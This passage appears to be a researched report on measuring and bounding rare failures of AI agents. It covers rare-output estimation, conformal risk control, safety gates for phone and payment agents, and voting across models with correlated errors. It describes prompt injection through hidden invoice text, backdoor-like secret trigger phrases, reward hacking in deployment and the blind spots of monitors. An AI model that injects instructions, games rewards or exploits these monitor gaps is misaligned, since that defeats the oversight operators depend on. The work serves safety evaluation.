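| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each model generated its single answer by always picking the likeliest next piece of text, which hides most of its unlikely outputs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would score the same on a safety test of this kind, but their results differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers.

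As the proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers but otherwise close to the original. They compared candidate versions and chose the one expected to give the least variable estimates. Their results matched those of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. This reduction is much smaller than in the idealised example, probably because the importance weights are uneven in practice.

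The comparison cannot check the lowest estimates. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears on average only once in 10,000 plain samples, and some of the estimates are far lower. One, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check. The method also requires access to a model's internal parameters, so an operator who rents a commercial model over the internet could not use it without the developer's help.

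### Searching for rare inputs

Some failures are rare because few inputs cause them, so sampling more answers to ordinary queries won't find them. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a problem of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which introduced low-probability estimation for language models. They gave three very small models eight types of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of code, and asked how often the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. The models always chose the most likely token, so q(x) was 0 or 1 for every input, and all the randomness came from the inputs.

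Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each model on more than four billion random inputs for each type of text. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling used inputs that made the rare token more likely. Activation extrapolation fitted a probability distribution to values inside the model and extended it to the rare event, so it didn't need to find any input that caused the event. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

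Wu and Hilton nevertheless think that methods that don't search for failure-causing inputs may be necessary. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, but anyone can estimate that number's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaved only in response to a secret phrase, a search would have similar difficulty finding the phrase.

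Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Their alternative splits the rare event into a chain of more likely steps. At each step, the method discards the samples that fall below a threshold and generates variations of the rest. If one in ten of the remaining samples passes each threshold, nine steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. On small models, this method was often more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an operator worried about missing a serious failure might reasonably prefer it.

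A similar chain of steps works on commercial models that an evaluator can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens about 0.03% of the time and GPT-5.4 1.3% of the time, each at a high setting for reasoning effort. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers with the help of a small model, so the researchers stress that these are not rates in actual use. When they generated the prompts with a different model, the estimate for one open model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%.

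### Do the test queries resemble real ones?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they leave distribution shift to future work. But even small differences in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this when they had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

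Plain sampling confirmed the pattern on 100 of the requests. With 100 answers per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst rewordings. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

One way to get realistic queries is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training measures success), which was 21 times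 as common in use as predicted. The main cause seems to have been differences between the test and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than differences between the conversations.

For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, though they did better on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. The method also can't measure very rare failures, because it counts actual failures instead of extrapolating from near misses. Its threshold for detecting a new behaviour was about 0.003%, six times the invoice agent's rate of serious failures.

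### Is the dangerous tail visible in the sample?

The fitted line must also continue beyond the test data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked this on real user messages from a collection labelled as toxic, where the bad behaviour was to begin a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried. They identify three sources of error:

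- Chance affects which scores a small test happens to contain. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make the forecast too high.
- The true curve may bend away from the line. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line and too high if they rise more slowly.
- The test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of input. The line then describes only the other inputs, and the forecast is too low.

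In a constructed example of the third problem, a model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

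The invoice agent's systematic error on invoices with two account numbers is a more extreme case. Only one invoice in 200,000 has two account numbers, so a test of 1,000 invoices has a 99.5% chance of containing none. If the agent handles all other invoices correctly, those invoices provide no near misses to extrapolate from. The method can work for random error that increases gradually from one input to the next, but not for a systematic error absent from the sample.

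Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training needs a safeguard, because in a trial without one, the forecast became more accurate while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

### Can the judge recognise a failure?

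Every method here relies on a judge, either a rule or a model, to decide which outputs are bad, and the judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never misbehaved. False alarms probably don't explain most of the results that Angell and colleagues report. If they were equally likely for every request, Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% would imply a false alarm rate of at most about two in 100,000 answers. But the judge could make more mistakes on other models' answers.

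A judge that misses some failures makes every estimate too low, and one that misses an entire type of failure leaves it out of the estimate altogether. Importance sampling can't correct either mistake. The invoice operator can detect failures more easily than most, because a program can compare the account number in each payment with an approved record. Judging whether a prescription was appropriate, or whether an agent concealed something, is much harder.

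### Why a forecast is not a guarantee

Unlike a guarantee, the forecast has no stated level of confidence. The line through the ten highest scores gives a single number, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. An operator could add a safety margin, such as multiplying every forecast by ten. But the evidence for choosing that margin comes from a few kinds of query tested on particular models, and is of little help in predicting the size of the errors with invoices.

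Researchers have also checked the forecasts only over a limited range. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and their largest test of worst-query risk had 90,000 queries, less than a tenth of the invoice agent's million payments. Checking a forecast for a million payments would take about a million test payments, which would make the forecast largely unnecessary. The rule of three gives a weaker bound from the same number of tests, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the tail.

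A worrying forecast is more useful than a reassuring one. If ten test invoices come unusually close to a wrong payment, an engineer can examine them and fix the cause, whether or not the line fitted to their scores is accurate. Forecasts can also help engineers decide where to look for more failures. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked the better one 79% of the time.

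## What do conformal and related statistical guarantees promise?

A forecast from near misses depends on the shape of a curve at its far end, where nobody can check it. Conformal methods don't need such a curve. They work with any model, even a badly calibrated one, and their bounds hold for a finite number of labelled cases. But they assume exchangeability, which means that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Invoices from May and July are not exchangeable if a new kind of fraud began in June.

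### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In the common "split" version, the operator uses labelled cases held out from training to choose a threshold.

Suppose an agent reads blurred invoices and gives each supplier on file a probability of being the sender. The operator scores each labelled invoice as one minus the probability that the agent gave to the true sender. With n labelled invoices and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. For 99 invoices and an error rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest. For a new invoice, the agent scores each supplier as one minus its probability and lists every supplier whose score is no higher than the threshold.

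The list contains the true sender with at least 95% probability. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when it is sorted with the old scores. The new score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. A poor model has the same guarantee as a good one but produces longer lists.

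### Conformal risk control

An agent that pays invoices needs a limit on harm rather than a list of suppliers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let R̂(t) be the average loss on the n labelled cases when the agent uses threshold t, and let B be the largest possible loss. The operator chooses the least cautious threshold for which

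n/(n + 1) × R̂(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

A weaker invoice agent, for example, would get about 6% of payments wrong if it paid every invoice. It gives each invoice a risk score, pays those at or below a threshold and defers the rest to a clerk. The loss is 1 if the agent makes a wrong payment and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The operator has 999 labelled invoices and sets α to 1%.

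| Pay if the risk score is at most | Invoices paid | Wrong payments | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 350 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 700 | 20 | 2.1% |
| No limit | 999 | 60 | 6.1% |

The operator chooses 0.05. The chance that the agent pays the next invoice and gets it wrong is then at most 1%.

To see why, suppose the operator knew the outcome of the next case and chose the least cautious threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. Exchangeability makes the next case equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The real operator doesn't know the next loss and counts it as B, the maximum, which adds the term B/(n + 1). The real threshold is therefore at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. Since more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss at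 the real threshold is also at most α.

The rule also uses nearly all of the permitted risk. If the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and the agent would exceed the limit without a threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In the example, the expected loss is between 0.8% and 1%, so an operator who chooses a limit of 1% should expect a wrong-payment rate close to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same in a test on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. With 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

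The guarantee fails if caution can cause harm, as when an agent defers an urgent prescription. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing only the average loss, which gives a lower curve but lacks the correction for a finite sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the guarantee also holds if adding one case to the data hardly affects the result.

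### How many labelled cases a rare failure needs

The term B/(n + 1) remains even if no labelled case fails, so α cannot be smaller than B/(n + 1). With B = 1, setting α to 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999 labelled cases, and with exactly that many, the agent must not fail on any labelled case it acts on. With fewer cases, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the agent must defer every case.

The loss can also be an amount of money. If the payment software blocks transfers above $50,000 and the operator wants an expected loss of at most $1 per invoice, the rule needs at least 49,999 labelled invoices. Lowering the cap reduces that number proportionally.

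A failure limit of 1% per action allows ten expected failures in 1,000 actions. Guaranteeing the limit of 10⁻⁸ calculated earlier for a million payments would require almost 100 million labelled cases.

The bound is also an average over the sets of labelled cases that an operator might collect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expectation covers both the calibration data and the new case. Some operators will draw a lucky sample and choose too loose a threshold, which then applies to every later action. In the example with 999 invoices and a 1% limit, the true rate of wrong payments would usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%.

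The true failure rate varies much more between operators when the limit depends on a single possible failure. With 999,999 cases and a limit of 10⁻⁶, about one operator in 20 would get a threshold whose true failure rate is above 3 × 10⁻⁶. The rule of three gives the same figure as its 95% confidence bound after a million trials without a failure. Conformal risk control appears to need a third as much data only because it bounds the average failure rate instead of giving a bound that holds with high confidence.

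### Why the guarantee doesn't cover each case

A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional one holds for each individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied work nevertheless describes conformal prediction as "personalized".

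Exact conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that any method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite average length wherever patients' characteristics vary continuously. The intuition, as Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, is that no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the data contain no direct information about how much that patient's outcome could vary. For an agent that acts or defers, the equivalent of an infinite range would be always deferring.

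A more modest aim is to cover every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of all cases. An operator can do this by lowering the overall error rate from α to αδ, because a group's errors cannot outnumber all errors. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the operator would set overall coverage to 99.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without more assumptions.

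A marginal limit of 1% allows the invoice agent to fail systematically on invoices that show two account numbers, because only one invoice in 200,000 does. To hold the failure rate to 1% within every group this rare, the operator would need an overall limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and about 20 million labelled invoices.

Guarantees are possible for specific groups, but as with multicalibration, somebody has to define the groups first. Lee and Ren describe the simplest approach, which is to divide the cases into bins and calibrate each one separately. A 1% limit for invoices with two account numbers then requires only 99 such invoices. A random sample would need about 20 million invoices to include that many, but the operator could search its archive for them. Lee and Ren's own method bounds a squared average of error rates across many overlapping groups, which keeps the rate low in most of them but not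 in all.

### Errors among the actions taken

In the worked example, the 1% limit applies to all invoices, including those the agent defers. Of the 500 invoices it paid, nine were wrong, or 1.8%. An agent that paid only one invoice in 100 and got every payment wrong would also meet the limit.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They compared two ways of deciding which of a model's answers to general-knowledge questions to release. A filter based on the model's own confidence released 20.2% of answers, of which 23.0% were wrong. A trained selector released 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. The filter released wrong answers to 4.6% of all questions and the selector to 4.5%. A limit on the chance of releasing a wrong answer would therefore barely distinguish the two systems, although someone who relies on the released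 answers would much prefer the selector.

The error rate among released outputs is harder to control. Loosening a threshold may lower this rate by adding mostly correct outputs, so the rate doesn't satisfy the condition for the simple conformal rule.

### Harmful taps on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a trained model called the Guardian estimates how risky it would be, given the screen and the user's original goal. The agent carries out actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold, which CORA calibrates to a stated risk limit instead of setting by hand. Riskier actions go to a second model, which decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider.

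Feng and colleagues' formula bounds the chance that a proposed action is both harmful and carried out. If the limit is 1% and the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that a 1% limit ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average.

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 benign ones that they wrote. On the harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above the 3.6% of AutoGLM, a phone agent without a safeguard. GPT-5's was 0.4%, which they attribute to excessive caution or to stopping too early. CORA responded correctly to 80% of the harmful tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM and 38% for GPT-5. Its rate of needless interruptions on the benign tasks was 0.4%. On another benchmark, MobileRisk,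 it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones.

These results don't test the guarantee, because the researchers deliberately kept the new tasks separate from the calibration data. The guarantee also treats actions as exchangeable, although each tap depends on the previous one and apps change often. Feng and colleagues split the data into blocks and can weight it by how often each app is used, but the weights help only if they reflect the shift that occurs.

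### A rare dangerous field

A single limit for a whole action can hide failures in its most dangerous part. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that reads an invoice from an email in which hidden text redirects the payment to another account. Most fields in the payment instruction are harmless. If a fraction p of all fields are dangerous, a limit of α on the average violation rate across fields permits a rate of up to α/p in the dangerous ones. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields named a target such as a recipient or account, so an average limit of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of them. In one test, a method with an average limit of 10% had violations in only 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

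Their remedy is to sort fields by role, such as target, credential, command or content, and calibrate a threshold for each role. They tested it on recorded runs of six models under attacks that planted instructions in emails, web pages and documents. With a limit of 1% for target fields, the violation rate was between 0% and 0.3%, compared with up to 21.2% for methods that used one threshold for all fields. These figures come from a diagnostic score with access to the attacker's text. With a score that an operator could use in practice, violations stayed equally low at a limit of 2%.

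In a comparison using the realistic score, the method blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. Task success fell from 35.1% without a defence to 9.9% when the agent abandoned suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when the software restored a trusted value instead.

Separate calibration requires enough labelled examples of each role. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credential fields per model, too few for a 1% limit, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then applies only to the pool as a whole, and failures could again be concentrated in credentials. Even combined, the six models provided only about 91 credential fields, while a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires about 300.

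The method also assumes that past and future fields with the same role are exchangeable, including how often attackers target them. In these tests, attackers attacked 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they attack only one in 1,000 in real use, the method would meet a 1% limit even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore offer a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Neither version covers a wrong choice of tool, a missing action or actions in the wrong order.

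### Harm spread over several steps

An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note to an outsider. Each step may look harmless on its own. Averaging over steps also understates how often tasks cause harm. If every task had 100 steps and ended in one leak, only 1% of steps would be harmful even though every task caused harm.

In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) calibrate over whole tasks instead. They list the harmful events in advance and give a task a loss of 1 if any of them occurs before the gate stops the agent. They replay past tasks at each threshold and apply the usual conformal rule to these losses. Only whole tasks need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way.

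The method was tested on 984 recorded tasks for each of two models with 14 billion parameters, using half the tasks for calibration and half for testing in each of 200 random splits. A gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps kept that share within its limit, but at three of the four settings reported, 13% to 23% of tasks still caused harm, the same rate as with no gate. Gates calibrated on whole tasks kept the average harm below the limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every task.

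With 492 tasks for calibration, the lowest possible limit is about 0.2% per task. A limit of 10⁻⁶ would need almost a million complete recorded tasks, which are much harder to collect and label than single actions. The guarantee also covers only the harms on the list. The software detects leaks by looking for exact matches, so it could miss an agent that paraphrases private information. The replays are valid only if the gate gives the agent no warnings before stopping it, since a warning could change what the agent does next.

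### Guarantees that hold at every moment

The methods described so far calibrate once and then apply a fixed threshold. An operator who keeps checking results and updating the model needs an anytime-valid bound, which holds at all times simultaneously. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers it releases. The hospital updates its model every week. A cluster of early errors would breach the contract even if the average error rate over the year were within the limit.

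The method works like a gambler betting that the error rate among released answers is below α. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and uses a bet size λ. Each correct release multiplies the money by 1 + λα, each wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α), and a withheld answer leaves it unchanged. If the true error rate is α or higher, the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, then caps the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ at δ. Reaching 1/δ at any time is therefore evidence that the error rate is below α.

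With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, the gambler needs 122 correct releases in a row to turn 1 unit into 20, the target when δ = 5%. One error cancels the gains from about 26 correct releases. Khosravi and Huo run one such bet for each of 15 thresholds, divide δ among them, and use the loosest threshold that has passed.

On eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, the method kept the error rate within the limit in all 480 simulated streams. In the main comparison, with limits of 5% to 25%, it released 53% of answers on average, while ordinary conformal risk control released no answers on six of the eight sets. The method also stayed within the limit in five live tests in which the model kept learning. When the researchers deliberately arranged questions in difficult orders, it stayed within the limit in all 16 tests but released no answers in nine of them.

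The method does not require exchangeability, but it needs an automatic checker that labels answers reliably, and it assumes that looser thresholds have higher error rates and that conditions change only slowly. If the checker is fast enough to run before release, the operator could block every answer that fails. The statistical bound is more useful when the check's result arrives after release.

The bound is weak for very rare failures because it allows the error rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of releases. After a million releases, that margin is still on the order of 0.1%, a thousand times a limit of 10⁻⁶.

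### When certification is impossible

Kotte (2026) asks a more basic question in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*: whether any threshold could meet the target. The answer is a more general form of the earlier limit on selective prediction, that a score can only select among the correct answers that exist. Let μ be the system's average loss if it releases everything, and M the largest possible loss. If μ is above the target α, the system must withhold at least

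(μ − α)/(M − α)

of its outputs. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% when picking out names in news text, so with a target of 10% it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, however good its confidence scores are.

The invoice agent, with five serious failures per million payments, could meet a target of 10⁻⁶ by deferring only about four invoices per million. The difficulty is identifying those four and collecting enough labelled cases to show that the threshold works.

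Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target error rate, with targets between 5% and 20%. Certifying a combination meant guaranteeing, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among released outputs would be below the target. Kotte certified 51 combinations with Hoeffding's bound, 72 with the empirical Bernstein bound and 80 (11%) with a betting test. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data. Most failures to certify occurred because the model's error rate was well above the target, as the formula predicts.

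The choice of test matters far more for rare failures. To certify a rate of 10⁻⁶ from error-free releases, Hoeffding's bound would need about 1.5 trillion releases because it allows for the largest possible variation in losses. The Bernstein bound would need about seven million because it uses the observed variation. The betting test would need at least 4.6 million.

All these certificates depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. Rahman and colleagues cite a standard result that a shift can raise the expected loss by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. When α is tiny, even a small shift can raise the bound far above it. In the earlier example, where invoices with two account numbers became a hundred times more common, the distance is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A bound of 10⁻⁵ then rises to about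 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is how often the agent would fail.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses this reliance on exchangeability with an approach that Kotte describes as giving different weights to the calibration cases. But weighting can't overcome the minimum share of withheld outputs. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 tests exceeded a 10% target. Adjusting the threshold after each result worked well for gradual changes but did no better in these tests, where the models' average loss on the new data was at least 40%.

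A monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including withheld ones, met the target in all 16 tests by withholding any output it couldn't certify. Kotte proves that if a system receives feedback only on whether its released outputs were right, and conditions can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target at all times. The invoice agent's operator would therefore need to record what the agent would have paid on deferred invoices and have the clerk check those answers too.

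## Does using several models and voting remove rare failures?

A statistical bound limits how often a system may fail, but the remaining failures take effect. With redundancy, several systems do the same job, and the operator acts only on an answer that most of them give.

Suppose three models read every invoice, and the payment software uses an account number only if at least two of them report it. Each model gets the number wrong on one invoice in 1,000, so p = 10⁻³. If the models fail independently, exactly two of them fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability p³. The chance that at least two fail is therefore

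3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²,

which is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than for one model. The chance of a wrong payment may be lower still. Two models that fail may report different wrong numbers, in which case there is no majority and a clerk can decide.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures occur on invoices that all three models get wrong in the same way. These common-cause failures have probability 0.1p. The other failures, with probability 0.9p for each model, are still independent. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

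0.1p + 3(0.9p)² = 10⁻⁴ + 2.4 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1 in 10,000. Voting now lowers the failure rate only tenfold, and extra models hardly help, because they reduce only the second term.

| Share of failures common to all models | Wrong majorities per million, three models | Wrong majorities per million, five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

Three independent agents, each as reliable as the invoice agent, would easily meet the operator's target of about 10⁻⁸ serious failures per payment by voting. But if they shared a tenth of their failures, there would be a 39% chance of at least one large loss in a million payments. To meet the target, they could share at most 0.2% of their failures.

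### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had long protected against broken parts by running three copies of the hardware and taking a vote. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The reliability calculation assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

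The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

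Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The researchers believed that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Experience didn't prevent shared faults, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

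Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility is that debugging removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They limited their conclusion to one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

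Voting did help in this experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that the average version failed on 0.070% of inputs and the average vote of three versions failed on 0.0037%, a 19-fold reduction. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

The benefit of voting is less clear for better programs. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the 1986 data, the benefit first shrank and then grew. In another experiment, with 20 programs, voting reduced failures only two- to fivefold in the conditions where the programs were most reliable, but 12-fold and 64-fold in two conditions where they failed more often. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict whether the benefit will grow or shrink, and rejected a general claim that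 three ordinary programs are a better investment than one excellent program.

Some systems use a stricter rule than a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that turned red whenever two programs disagreed. The invoice operator could pay only when all three models report the same number. In the example where the models share a tenth of their failures, this rule would send about 0.3% of invoices to a clerk and stop nearly all the independent errors. The shared errors, which affect 1 in 10,000 invoices, would still go through because all three models would agree on the wrong number.

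### Why testing cannot confirm independence

Butler and Finelli argued that, at the very low failure rates for which redundancy is most attractive, an operator cannot show that its own models fail independently.

Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two or more should fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If a shared flaw makes the true rate 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

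An experiment can therefore refute independence, as the 1986 one did, but can't confirm it at such rates. A better formula doesn't solve this problem, because a voted system of three fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together. Assessors have to measure those joint failures directly or test the whole voted system, and either approach needs as many trials as testing a single system to the same standard.

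### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models from different companies make independent errors, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
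|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more if they came from the same company or, on HuggingFace, had the same underlying architecture. But using models from separate companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

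More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. The cause is uncertain. Better models may no longer make careless errors, so that their remaining mistakes are on questions where one wrong option is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth and stronger models may choose those more often. They also cite research that found similar internal representations in different models. Strong models make fewer errors overall, so two of them may still be wrong together less often than two weak ones.

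The same overlap weakens review by a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, the reviewing model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Reviewers therefore tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

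The vote scored higher than the models' average of about 0.75 and higher than 11 of the 15 individual models. Its shortfall probably comes partly from the fact that weak and strong models counted equally, and a vote among only the top few might have done better. Some shared errors also came from the test itself, because several of the hardest questions were about a document that the researchers had not supplied to any of the models. Three models that all read the same forged invoice would have a similar problem.

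### Two studies of voting with generated programs

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, and two research groups revisited N-version programming in 2026. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the benefits were modest. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents and called the approach a useful engineering strategy.

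| | Nogueira and colleagues | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 224 programming-contest problems, neither very easy nor very hard for models | The 1986 missile specification |
| Programs | Written by 12 models in five languages | 48, from agents with different models and languages |
| Test for admission | Three basic tests | 200 random tests |
| What counted as failure | Any failed test on a problem | Each failed input out of a million |
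| Average result for one program | Failed on 12% of problems | Failed on 387 inputs |
| Average result for a vote of three | Failed on 10% of problems | Failed on 131 inputs |

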